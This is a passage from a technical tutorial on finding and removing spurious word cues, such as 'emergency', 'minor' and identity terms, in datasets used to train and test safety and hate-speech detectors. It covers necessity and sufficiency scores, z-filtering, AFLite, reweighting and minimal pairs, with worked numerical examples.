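| Word | Would changing it change the true label? | Would the correlation hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| whiskers | No | Probably not in a general chat service |
| minor | Yes in "minor wound", no in "a sonata in A minor" | Weakly, since people in trouble may play it down |
| crisis | Sometimes, but not in "midlife crisis" | Probably, but less strongly than in the dataset |
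| emergency | Sometimes, but not in "emergency exit" | In a medical service, but perhaps not in a delivery service |
| a racial slur | Often, if a neutral name replaces it | On most platforms, but not where the group has reclaimed the word |
| name of an ethnic group | Depends on the replacement | On a forum where most mentions are hostile |

The causal and deployment criteria often agree. Eisenstein's explanation is that word frequencies vary a great deal between kinds of text while word meanings are fairly stable, so a correlation that does not depend on meaning is less likely to carry over. Some of these correlations do carry over, however. If a hospital treats its most serious cases in ward 7, "ward 7" will predict high-stakes messages while that arrangement lasts, even though changing the number in a message would not change the patient's condition. A detector for that hospital could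 reasonably use the phrase, but a developer who wanted to sell the detector to other hospitals should treat it as a confounder.

It is hard to decide whether "emergency" is a confounder because its effect depends on the words around it. Replacing it with "party" in "there's an emergency at the pool" removes the danger. The danger in "my father has crushing chest pain, is this an emergency?" remains without the word, and "the driver can use the emergency exit" involves no danger at all. No single label for the word fits all three uses. The problem is a detector that responds to "emergency" alone, and deleting the word from the dataset would hide that problem without teaching the detector to tell the uses apart.

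### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the causal criterion more precise by asking two questions about a word w and a label y. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that a text with the word and the label would lose the label if another word replaced w. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added w:

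$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{\text{without } w} \neq y \mid w \text{ present},\, Y = y)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(Y_{\text{with } w} = y \mid w \text{ absent},\, Y \neq y)$$

"Whiskers" is irrelevant because it scores near zero on both necessity and sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the best-known spurious cues are instead necessary but not sufficient. In natural language inference, for example, removing "not" from a contradiction usually destroys the contradiction, but adding it to a random sentence seldom creates one. A necessary word can also be overrepresented. Crowd workers tended to write contradictions by negating the premise, so the correlation between "not" and the contradiction label came partly from the word's meaning and partly from the workers' habit.

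To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature with other text that fitted the context, then labelled the new examples themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for overlap between the words of the premise and the hypothesis, and 0 for a punctuation mark they had planted. They describe the sample as 20 random examples. If they used 20 examples for each estimate, the 95% interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.56 to 0.94, and the true value for the punctuation mark could be as high as 0.17. The estimates would then be precise enough to separate "not" from punctuation, but not to rank fifty candidate words.

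An auditor could apply the same method to "emergency". If replacing the word changed the label of 6 out of 20 high-stakes messages, and adding it changed the label of 2 out of 20 low-stakes ones, its PN would be 0.3 and its PS 0.1. Both are averages over the contexts in the sample, so a dataset with more mentions of "emergency exits" would give different values.

The distinction also affects how to test a detector. A tester can swap an irrelevant word and check that the detector's output stays the same. This test doesn't work for a necessary word, because swapping it should change the output. The tester has to keep the word and vary its context instead, and the result then depends on how hard the new contexts are. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model, on non-entailment items whose hypotheses shared most or all of their words with the premise. It got 93.6% right on such items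 from MultiNLI but 56.2% on a challenge set that also required it to handle the passive voice and words like "probably". A detector might likewise do well on "emergency exit" and badly on "the emergency was last year, and everyone is fine now".

Labelling edited texts is slow, so Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, estimate both probabilities from an existing dataset. If X is the rest of the text and the word favours label y, their formulas simplify to

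$$\text{PN} = 1 - \frac{P(y \mid w \text{ absent}, X)}{P(y \mid w \text{ present}, X)}$$

$$\text{PS} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{not } y \mid w \text{ present}, X)}{P(\text{not } y \mid w \text{ absent}, X)}$$

They prefer necessity and sufficiency to the difference in the label's probability with and without the word because that difference shrinks when other words already indicate the label. In a dataset of book reviews, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. Suppose a message already mentions a haemorrhage, and adding "emergency" raises the probability of high stakes from 90% to 95%. The difference is only 0.05, but the sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Necessity is also small in this case, at 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 0.05.

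The formulas depend on a good description of X. Without X, "whiskers" in the running example would have a sufficiency of 1 for the low-stakes label, because all four messages containing it are low-stakes. The formulas also assume that a word never pushes the label in opposite directions in different texts. "Minor" violates this assumption because "a minor injury" sounds less serious than "an injury", while "he keeps messaging a minor" sounds more serious than "he keeps messaging a colleague".

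Cheng and colleagues tested the method on the words that Wang and Culotta's annotators had labelled. On the toxic comments, only 29% of the words it flagged as spurious were spurious, compared with 42% for the simpler effect estimates. Picking at random from the labelled words would give about 39%. Accuracy rose to 63% when they trained a further classifier on some of the human labels. An auditor can use the estimates to decide which words to read first, but still has to read them.

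### Identity terms in hate-speech data

Words for groups of people, such as "Muslims" and "women", are the best-studied doubtful cues. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues drew attention to classifiers that had learned to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. They balanced the data by adding non-toxic examples.

Whether a group's name is causally irrelevant to the label depends on what replaces it. "I hate women" is still hateful if another group's name replaces "women", but it is no longer hate speech if "oranges" does, because hate speech by definition targets a protected group. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) conclude that a good classifier should treat a group's name as necessary but not sufficient for hate speech.

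Balkır and colleagues measured both quantities for the predictions of six BERT classifiers, not for the true labels. They used a language model to repeatedly rewrite parts of short hateful sentences. Necessity was roughly how often the prediction changed when the rewritten parts included the group's name, and sufficiency was roughly how often it stayed the same when the name was kept but other words changed. They trained the rewriting model only on harmless text, because a model trained on everything might have continued "Muslims" with something hateful, and the classifier would then have been right to flag it. The next table compares sufficiency with false alarms for three of the classifiers, each trained on a different dataset.

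| Training data | Group | Sufficiency of the group's name | Neutral or positive statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate labels | women | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate labels | Muslims | 0.81 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse labels | women | 0.43 | 31% |
| Davidson, abuse labels | Muslims | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, abuse labels | women | 0.64 | 42% |
| Vidgen, abuse labels | Muslims | 0.88 | 96% |

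High sufficiency was clearly associated with false alarms, and the same classifier could treat two groups very differently. An auditor should therefore check each name separately, but this can miss a cue spread across many names. Zhou and colleagues added sentences to Yelp reviews so that country names appeared with high ratings and city names with low ones. BERT learned the pattern and applied it to countries and cities absent from its training data. Its accuracy was 65.0% when the pattern held and 38.1% when the researchers reversed it. A dataset could associate ethnic groups with hate in the same way without mentioning any one group often enough to produce a high z-statistic.

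Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, studied hate-speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets whose creators had avoided collecting posts by keyword. For each platform, they scored tokens by pointwise mutual information with the hateful label. They then rescaled the scores and averaged them across platforms, so that tokens specific to one platform, such as "RT" for a retweet, ranked lower.

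Two annotators with backgrounds in linguistics and language technology, and experience of working with NGOs on hate speech, labelled the top 200 tokens. They saw five random posts containing each token and decided whether it was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they had discussed their differences. The two decisions give four types of token:

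| | Refers to an identity | Does not refer to an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs | "kill", "stupid", "filthy" |
| Spurious | "Muslims", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "kids" |

Ramponi and Tonelli then trained BERT on each platform after either removing the spurious tokens from the training posts or masking them (replacing them all with one special token). They treated the identity tokens and the others separately, and tested every detector on all four platforms. The next table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes, and the false positive rate on posts that contain the spurious identity tokens.

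| Training data | Twitter, tested on Stormfront | Twitter, tested on Gab | Gab, tested on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.7 / 40.2% | 66.0 / 41.7% | 64.5 / 29.2% |
| Identity tokens removed | 67.0 / 21.7% | 65.7 / 28.0% | 65.1 / 21.9% |
| Identity tokens masked | 63.1 / 11.6% | 65.1 / 24.1% | 65.6 / 15.0% |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 67.1 / 36.9% | 66.7 / 40.6% | 64.5 / 26.0% |

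Masking the identity tokens halved the average false positive rate, from 23.6% to 11.8%, across the twelve combinations of different training and test platforms. It also lowered macro F1 in eleven of them, with an average drop of about 2 points across all twelve. Masking the other spurious tokens had mixed effects. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking works better than removal because, when a token is removed, the neighbouring words become cues instead.

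The loss in F1 suggests that the identity tokens had provided some real evidence that held across platforms. This is expected, since a post that mentions no group is unlikely to be hate speech, and the ranking had favoured tokens that predicted hate on all four platforms. Many of these tokens would therefore count as legitimate by the deployment criterion. Ramponi and Tonelli call them spurious because their meaning is not hateful and because detectors that rely on them wrongly flag posts about groups that are already targets of abuse. Whether to treat the tokens as spurious is thus partly a question of fairness, which more data cannot settle. Macro F1 also does not show how many of the new errors were missed attacks on the same groups, which a developer would need to know before adopting the method.

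### From a ranked list to a decision

An auditor can combine the criteria by working down the list of predictive words in a fixed order. The list should rank words by a measure of the strength of the evidence, such as the z-statistic, and show each word's count under each label. It should also include combined entries for related words, such as the names of ethnic groups or phrases about pets, because each may be too rare to stand out alone.

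The auditor then reads random texts containing the word, from both classes. Ramponi and Tonelli's five examples per token are a reasonable minimum, but a sample of five will miss a use that makes up a fifth of the word's occurrences about one time in three. A sample of 20 will miss it about one time in a hundred. From these texts, the auditor can tell almost at once whether "whiskers" is a confounder, and can see whether "minor" mostly describes injuries, errands or children.

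For the remaining words, the auditor replaces the word in perhaps 20 texts and asks someone who has not seen the originals to label the edited texts. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, where the edit should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit should flip it. Both kinds of replacement are important for identity terms, as "I hate oranges" shows. If the label never changes, the word is probably irrelevant. If the label changes in some contexts, the auditor should keep the word and look for texts in which the word appears with the less common label.

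The next check compares the word's frequency in each class with its frequency in another source, preferably a labelled sample of the messages the detector will receive. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) describes the general principle of learning only relationships that hold across data sources. Two datasets from GPT-4o, or two that borrowed prompts from AdvBench, are not independent enough. A word that fails the check is a likely confounder. Passing is weaker evidence that it isn't one, because "Muslims" would pass on the four platforms above.

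The decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Leaving a confounder in place inflates test scores and causes false alarms, which may fall mainly on one group. Treating a legitimate word as a confounder can make a detector miss harmful content. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about word overlap from RoBERTa's activations, accuracy fell sharply on items where overlap suggested the wrong answer. Erasing a planted punctuation cue did little damage.

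Suppose that 2,000 messages a month contain "emergency" and 100 of them are high-stakes. A detector that flags them all raises 1,900 false alarms. If hiding the word during training cuts the false alarms to 100 but makes the detector miss 30 high-stakes messages, the developer avoids 60 false alarms for each extra miss. This is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 60 false alarms, which is unlikely in a medical service. The decision may be different for a test set, where keeping the word makes weak detectors look good and removing it makes the test less like real use.

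The ordinary test score is a poor guide to whether a word was correctly judged a confounder. When Wang and Culotta removed spurious words, AUROC rose by up to 20 to 30 percentage points on review sentences where those words suggested the wrong label, but fell by about 20 points where they suggested the right one. The overall score fell because the words suggested the right label in most sentences.

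Finally, the auditor records the reason for each decision. Ramponi and Tonelli propose that every dataset come with an "artifacts statement" listing at least the ten most predictive tokens for each class of interest, the definition of the class and the method used to rank the tokens. If the statement also included the verdict on each word, the results of the swaps and the intended use of the detector, a later developer could reconsider those verdicts. For example, a hospital and a delivery company could start from the same dataset and decide differently about "emergency".

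## Removing the samples that carry confounding words

Once an auditor decides a word is a confounder, the most direct remedy is to remove texts that contain it until it no longer predicts the label. But removing the wrong texts can make the word predict the opposite label, and removing every text with a suspicious word can eliminate most of the dataset.

### The high-stakes dataset and its filter

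McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but the messages relied too heavily on particular words to signal the stakes. So they had GPT-4o write situations first, and then messages that someone in each situation might send to a language model. They filtered the resulting dataset twice, first for unclear labels and then for confounding words.

GPT-4o wrote the situations in pairs, following requests that each named a topic, the people involved and the factor that should determine the stakes. One request named the environment as the topic, teachers and students as the people, and permanent harm as the factor. In the high-stakes situation, a class's beach clean-ups led to the discovery that a chemical plant was discharging untreated waste into the sea. In the low-stakes situation, pupils lost interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then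 wrote one message for each situation, in the same tone, language and style, with instructions to make the two messages as similar as the situations allowed.

Next, GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in the rating on the same scale. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They labelled the remaining messages low-stakes if they scored 1 to 3 and high-stakes if they scored 8 to 10. This should make the labels more reliable, but it may also strengthen word cues if GPT-4o is more confident about messages that state their stakes openly. Suppose "crisis" occurs in 20% of high-stakes messages, and the filter keeps 90% of those but only 60% of the other high-stakes messages. The share containing "crisis" then rises to

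$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.60} \approx 0.27$$

For the second filter, they trained a bag-of-words classifier on the labels, inspected its most important words, and removed the messages containing the most confounding ones. They give these examples of the most predictive words:

| Label | Predictive words |
|---|---|
| High-stakes | safety, trust, risking, crisis, crucial, emergency |
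| Low-stakes | minor, low, minimal, simple, delightful, whiskers |

Some of these words may have come from the instructions. "Crisis management" was one of the topics, and "loss of reputation or trust" was one of the factors. GPT-4o may also have picked up "low" from the request for a low-stakes situation. "Whiskers" is harder to explain, because both situations in a pair had the same topic, so pets should have appeared about equally often under both labels. GPT-4o seems to have described pets differently when nothing was wrong with them.

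McKenzie and colleagues do not report how many messages the filter removed, or whether they measured the classifier's 88.9% accuracy on the training data before or after removing them. It is also unclear whether they held out the messages used to measure it. If 88.9% is a held-out score from after the filtering, the dataset still had strong word cues, since that accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. If it was measured before the filtering, the strength of the remaining cues is unknown. The dataset is public, so anyone could check by training a new word-only classifier on the released messages.

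In a blog post about the work, McKenzie and colleagues describe the second filter differently, saying that they trained the bag-of-words classifier and removed the samples with the most confident predictions. This would remove different messages than a word filter. In the running example, naive Bayes gives a message with both "minor" and "crisis" a 30% probability of being high-stakes, so a word filter would remove it but a confidence filter would probably keep it. A message with ten weak cues for high stakes, each with a weight of 0.4, would get a score of 4, or a probability of 98%. A confidence filter would remove this message even if none of its words were strong enough to be on the word list.

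A confidence filter that ignores the labels also removes messages that the classifier gets confidently wrong. These are the messages a developer most wants to keep, because they are counterexamples to the cue, such as a message describing a dangerous injury that the writer calls minor.

All the published words are English, but 3,138 of the 8,000 messages in the curated dataset are in Hindi, German or French. Stock words in those languages would have been harder to find, because each language had only about a fifth as many messages as English. The filter also missed some English cues, since "emergency" and "minor wound" still caused errors in the finished probe. The probe generalised much better than a TF-IDF classifier, but the paper does not compare it with a probe trained on the unfiltered messages, so it is unclear whether the filter helped.

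### Which messages to remove

The next table shows what three different filters would leave if no message in the running example contains both "minor" and "crisis". For each word, it gives the high-stakes count first, then the low-stakes count.

| Filter | Removed | High-stakes left | Low-stakes left | "minor" | "crisis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2, 30 | 25, 5 |
| Remove every message with either word | 62 | 73 | 65 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
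| Remove messages where the word and the label agree | 55 | 75 | 70 | 2, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Subsample to equal counts | 48 | 80 | 72 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |

Removing every message with either word discards nearly a third of the dataset, and the loss grows steeply as more words are added to the list. If 50 confounding words each occurred independently in 5% of messages, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of messages would contain none of them. Removal also leaves no examples of the words in the detector's training data. Naive Bayes would ignore "crisis", while a probe might still respond to it because it is similar to "disaster" and other words that remain in the dataset.

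Removing only the messages in which the word and the label agree keeps the useful counterexamples but reverses both cues. It leaves "minor" in two high-stakes messages and no low-stakes ones, and "crisis" in five low-stakes messages and no high-stakes ones. The naive Bayes weight of "crisis" goes from 1.47 to about −1.8, so the classifier counts the word as evidence that a message is low-stakes. For a detector of high-stakes messages, that is arguably worse than the original cue.

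Subsampling keeps the counterexamples and an equal number of messages that agree with the cue. Here, it randomly removes 28 low-stakes messages with "minor" and 20 high-stakes messages with "crisis". It removes the fewest messages of the three filters but leaves the classes slightly different in size, so "crisis" occurs in 6.3% of high-stakes messages and 6.9% of low-stakes ones. Removing eight more high-stakes messages that contain neither word would make both the class sizes and the rates equal.

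Equal counts are a sensible goal for a word like "whiskers", which has nothing to do with the label. "Crisis" is partly a legitimate cue, so the auditor might instead aim for the ratio found in real traffic. If "crisis" appears in twice as many high-stakes messages as low-stakes ones in real traffic, the auditor could keep ten high-stakes messages with the word and the five low-stakes ones, removing 15 messages instead of 20.

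Removing messages also changes the counts of other words. Suppose "urgent" occurs in 12 messages of each class, and 10 of the 12 high-stakes ones also contain "crisis". Removing 20 of the 25 high-stakes messages with "crisis" would remove about 8 of those 10. "Urgent" would then occur in about 4 high-stakes messages and 12 low-stakes ones, so it would start to predict low stakes when it previously predicted neither class. The auditor should therefore remove messages in small batches and refit the word-only classifier after each batch.

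Some word will always top the new list, so the auditor also needs a stopping rule. It is reasonable to stop once no word judged to be a confounder predicts the label beyond a chosen limit. Continuing until the word-only score reaches chance would also remove the effect of words like "bomb", which are legitimate evidence.

### Filtering by z-statistic

The z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues can automate the choice of texts. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) introduces a method called z-filtering. It rejects samples that contribute to high z-statistics between the label and features that should not determine it. An auditor could apply the idea to the words in a safety dataset as follows:

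1. List the confounding words and choose a limit for z.
2. Put the texts in random order and start with an empty set of accepted texts.
3. Take the next text and, for each listed word it contains, calculate what the word's z-statistic for the text's label would be if the text joined the accepted set.
4. Accept the text if every one of these values is within the limit, and set it aside otherwise.
5. After the last text, go back through those set aside, because later texts may have made room for them. Stop when a pass accepts nothing new.

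With a z limit of 2 and p₀ fixed at 1/2, the filter in the running example would keep eight low-stakes messages with "minor" alongside the two high-stakes ones. This gives z = (8 − 2)/√10 ≈ 1.9, and a ninth low-stakes message would raise z to 2.1. The filter would also keep 13 high-stakes messages with "crisis" alongside the five low-stakes ones. In total, it would remove 34 messages, 14 fewer than subsampling to equal counts.

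The filter removes fewer messages because it tolerates some imbalance, and "minor" is still four times as frequent in low-stakes messages. The same limit allows less imbalance as the dataset grows. With ten times as many messages in the same proportions, the filter would keep 34 low-stakes messages with "minor" and 20 high-stakes ones, a ratio of 1.7. In a very large dataset, the auditor should therefore filter only words whose log ratio is also large.

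The 2022 paper applied z-filtering to SNLI and MultiNLI along with newly generated items. Models trained on the results generalised better than models trained on the original datasets, though the new items may deserve part of the credit. The generated items also had to pass a second test, in which a model M, trained on the original dataset, had to give the item's label l a high enough probability:

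$$p_M(l \mid P, H) > \tau$$

Here P is the premise, H is the hypothesis and τ is the threshold. The rejected items were mostly ungrammatical or mislabelled. But M was trained on a dataset with word cues, so it may also assign a low probability to a correct item that contradicts them. GPT-4o's confidence ratings could have had a similar effect on the high-stakes dataset. A developer who uses both filters should read some of the texts the confidence filter rejects, to check for counterexamples that the z-filter depends on.

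### AFLite

A z-filter works only on features that someone has listed. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, needs no list because it removes texts that simple classifiers can label reliably. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to filter a set of commonsense problems. It was cheaper than an earlier adversarial filter, which retrained a large model at every iteration. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed the method and tested it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

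1. Train a language model on a small random sample of the dataset, then set that sample aside permanently. Use the model to convert each remaining text into a list of numbers, or features.
2. Choose t of the remaining texts at random, train a linear classifier on their features, and use it to predict the labels of the others. Repeat this m times with new random choices.
3. Calculate each text's predictability score, which is the share of the predictions for it that were correct.
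4. Remove up to k texts with the highest scores, provided that the scores are at least τ.
5. Return to step 2 with the texts that remain. Stop when fewer than k texts reach τ, or when the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size n.

The reason for using these scores is that, averaged over many random splits, the held-out accuracy of the classifiers is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

where S is the set of remaining texts and pᵢ is the predictability score of text i. Ideally, the filter would find the subset with the lowest held-out accuracy, but there are far too many subsets to try. AFLite instead removes the texts that contribute most to the accuracy. The result is only an approximation because the scores of the remaining texts change when others disappear.

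If the slice size k is too large, the filter can reverse a cue instead of removing it. Suppose the features in the running example are word counts. The 30 low-stakes messages with "minor" would tend to get high scores and the two high-stakes ones low scores. Removing all 30 in one pass would leave "minor" only in high-stakes messages. If AFLite removes only a few at a time, the word's weight shrinks after each pass, and the remaining messages become harder to predict from it. Smaller slices require more computing.

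The first step discards the training sample because the language model was trained on its labels, which would make those texts look unusually predictable. *WinoGrande* trained on and then discarded 6,000 of its 53,000 problems. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models infer the order of events in a text, used a simpler version as a baseline. It took features from language models without extra training, trained 20 logistic regressions on random subsets, and removed the training examples that the regressions predicted correctly more than 80% of the time.

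Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with planted cues. The points belonged to two classes arranged in concentric circles, which no straight line could separate. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class and gave the rest random features, so a linear classifier could do well. AFLite removed many of the points with planted cues. The linear classifier then performed poorly again, while a classifier that could draw curved boundaries still solved the task.

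On SNLI, the filter reduced the training set from about 550,000 items to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues also trained a model on 182,000 randomly chosen items to check whether any improvement came from the filter's choice of items. The next table gives accuracy on some of their out-of-distribution tests, including HANS, a challenge set in which the hypothesis reuses words or phrases from the premise.

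| Test | All items | AFLite selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 94.1% | 56.6% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise | 28.2% | 46.3% | 19.6% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase of the premise | 21.7% | 38.5% | 13.8% |
| Diagnostic items on world knowledge | 51.8% | 53.9% | 56.4% |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9% | 79.1% | 68.4% |
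| Stress test, noise | 79.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

Models trained on the third of the data that AFLite kept did better on HANS than models trained on the full dataset, but the differences elsewhere were small, and a random third did best on world knowledge. The HANS results need caution because they cover only items for which "entailment" is the wrong answer, so a model that chose "entailment" less often would score higher. On the complete-phrase items, the scores for the filtered data also had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across five training runs. Still, the random third did much worse on HANS than the full dataset, which shows that losing two-thirds of the data hurts performance and that AFLite's selection more than made up for the loss.

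AFLite removes easily predicted texts on the assumption that they are likely to contain spurious cues. That is doubtful for safety data, where a text may be easy to predict because its harm is obvious. With features from a language model, AFLite would tend to remove plain requests for help with a bombing and keep obscure or borderline ones. In ImageNet, a large image dataset, it similarly tended to keep unusual pictures, such as a monarch butterfly's cocoon among the butterflies.

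An auditor can avoid much of this problem by using only the counts of confounding words as features. AFLite would then remove texts that these words make predictable, alone or in combination, but would have no information about "bomb". This version cannot find cues that nobody has listed. To look for those, the auditor could run the full version separately and read the texts with the highest scores, without removing them automatically.

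### Deleting, masking and reweighting

The auditor could instead delete only the confounding words, which preserves the size of the dataset but can break sentences or change their meaning. "It's only a minor wound" becomes "It's only a wound", which is less reassuring, and "I'm having a midlife crisis" becomes nonsense. A classifier can also start using neighbouring words as cues, as Ramponi and Tonelli suggested.

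The effect of masking depends on which words share a replacement mark. If "minor" and "crisis" share one, it occurs in 27 high-stakes and 35 low-stakes messages, and its z is only 1.0 because the two cues nearly cancel. If "minor" shares a mark with "whiskers", and no message contains both words, the mark occurs in two high-stakes and 34 low-stakes messages. Its z is 5.3, so it is an even stronger cue than "minor" was. A detector can learn to rely on this mark, though real messages won't contain it. If the developer also masks the words in real messages, the detector can't use these words even where they matter.

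Reweighting keeps the texts intact and changes how much each one counts in training. A common rule gives a text with word w and label y the weight

$$\frac{P(w)\,P(y)}{P(w, y)}$$

which makes the word and the label independent in the weighted data. The next table applies the rule to three groups of messages in the running example: those with "minor", those with "crisis" and those with neither.

| Messages | High-stakes weight | Low-stakes weight |
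|---|---|---|
| With "minor" | 8.00 | 0.53 |
| With "crisis" | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| With neither | 0.95 | 1.06 |

Both words now have equal weighted counts in the two classes, and each class still has a total weight of 100. However, the two high-stakes messages with "minor" count as much as 16 ordinary messages, so the detector may learn their other peculiarities. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

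$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective size for these weights is about 122, less than the 152 messages that subsampling would leave. Reducing weights without increasing any works better here. Giving each low-stakes message with "minor" a weight of 1/15, each high-stakes message with "crisis" 1/5 and every other message 1 balances the counts and yields an effective size of about 158.

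Reweighting suits naive Bayes, logistic regression and simple probes. It may have less effect on a large guard model that can fit every training text almost perfectly, because little error is left for the weights to scale. Subsampling is safer for such a model because it removes the surplus texts.

A developer with access to some real data may gain more by adding texts than by removing them. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from the target source to a probe's training data raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. They did not design this as a remedy for word cues, and some of the gain probably came from learning the target's topics and style. But the probe can also learn from these examples how the words occur in the texts it will classify, which it cannot learn from filtered synthetic messages.

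### Filtering the training set, the test set or both

Developers filter a training set to produce a better detector, and a test set to measure detectors more accurately. If they filter only the training set, the ordinary test set does not reliably show whether the filter helped, because the cue still predicts the label there. An out-of-distribution test is better if its data do not have the same cues.

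Filtering only the test set shows how much an existing detector relies on the cue. In the earlier comparison, detector A led on the full test by using a cue, but on the texts without the cue it would score 70% to detector B's 90%. Filtering the test set is often the only option for comparing published guard models, since an auditor usually cannot retrain them.

Filtering both sets shows whether a detector can learn the task without the cue. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with AFLite and found that model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human performance remained high. Spurious cues may not account for the whole drop. AFLite removes items whose labels models predict easily, including any that are easy for legitimate reasons, and the filtered training set was also much smaller.

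An auditor can often keep all the test texts and report separate scores for texts where the cue agrees with the label, texts where it disagrees and texts without the cue. In the running example, "minor" and "crisis" agree with the label in 55 messages, disagree in seven and are absent from 138. If a detector gets four of the seven right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy on such messages runs from about 18% to 90%. A useful test therefore needs many more messages where the cue and label disagree than a random sample is likely to contain.

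To avoid leaking test data, the auditor should split the dataset before filtering, choose the confounding words from the training part alone, and apply that list to the test part. Balancing the test part requires its labels, but the auditor should not use any detector's test results to decide which words to balance or when to stop. During cross-validation, each filtering step must use only the training folds, as must the choice of vocabulary.

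Filtering before the split can even push a word-only score below chance. Suppose the whole dataset has five high-stakes and five low-stakes messages with "crisis", and the auditor holds out one of the high-stakes ones. The training part then has four high-stakes and five low-stakes messages with the word, so the classifier learns to associate "crisis" with low stakes and becomes more likely to misclassify the held-out message. The same thing happens in reverse for a low-stakes message. Balancing the training and test parts separately avoids this.

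Test filtering can also favour one detector over another. A linear classifier trained on a language model's features is almost the same as a probe, so if AFLite filters a test set using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it keeps the texts that probes on that model are likely to get wrong. A probe on a different model would then have an unfair advantage, even if it were no better in real use. Filtering the test set by word counts is fairer when the aim is to compare probes.

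### Label errors, unequal classes and harder tests

Filters that remove predictable texts tend to keep mislabelled ones. If one of the two high-stakes messages containing "minor" is mislabelled, the error affects one in 32 messages containing the word before subsampling and one in four afterwards. Under the weighting rule above, that one message counts as eight. It is worth having a person check the labels of all the apparent counterexamples before filtering, because there are usually few of them and they have a large influence on the result.

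Filtering can also substantially raise the share of wrong labels across a whole dataset. Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts are mislabelled, and a filter keeps a third of the correctly labelled texts but 90% of the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 5.2%, so even a perfect detector would score only about 95% on the filtered data.

In an artificial experiment, Le Bras and colleagues flipped labels only on points with planted cues, and AFLite removed most of the flipped points. The cues probably matched the new labels, which would have made those points easy to predict. AFLite is more likely to keep a mislabelled safety text, because the text's words usually still fit its true label.

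Filtering can also unbalance the classes when most of the confounding words are associated with the same label. If no message contains both "minor" and "whiskers", removing every message with either word would leave 98 high-stakes and 66 low-stakes messages. A detector that labelled everything high-stakes would then be right 60% of the time. Removing 32 high-stakes messages at random would restore the balance but bring the total loss to 68 messages, more than a third of the dataset. Weighting the classes equally in training and using AUROC in testing would avoid this extra loss.

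A filtered test set is often harder than real use because it contains fewer clear cases. Imagine a service where 80% of messages are easy and 20% are hard, and a detector classifies 99% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones correctly. Its accuracy in use is 94.2%. If a filter keeps all the hard messages but only one in eight of the easy ones, its accuracy on the filtered test is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.20 \times 0.75}{0.10 + 0.20} = 0.83$$

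The lower figure is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing detectors, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to estimate how many mistakes to expect each day. That estimate requires an unfiltered, labelled sample of the service's own messages.

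## Writing paired examples that share their words

Filtering can only select from existing texts, and it discards some of them. A developer can instead write minimal pairs, giving each harmful example a harmless twin that keeps as many of its words as possible. In an example from Wu and Wei, a question about making counterfeit money became a harmful request to know which home printer produces "passable twenty pound notes". The harmless twin has the same wording, except that it asks about notes of stage money. "Printer", "passable" and "notes" each occur once under each label, so a detector cannot use them to distinguish the two requests.

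### Counterfactually augmented data

Minimal pairs for safety grew out of counterfactually augmented data, in which people edit existing texts just enough to change the label and add the edited versions to the training set. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) applied this to SNLI by revising either the premise or the hypothesis of each item. Revising only the premise leaves the same hypothesis with two labels, so the hypothesis alone no longer helps predict the label.

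A neural network given only the hypotheses got 69% of SNLI labels right. After retraining on a mixture of original and revised items, it got 44%. Retraining on the revised items alone lowered its accuracy by another 11.6 percentage points, which made it worse than always choosing the most common label. Most of the advantage over that baseline that remained with the mixture therefore came from the original items.

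The next table shows the accuracy of classifiers that saw both sentences.

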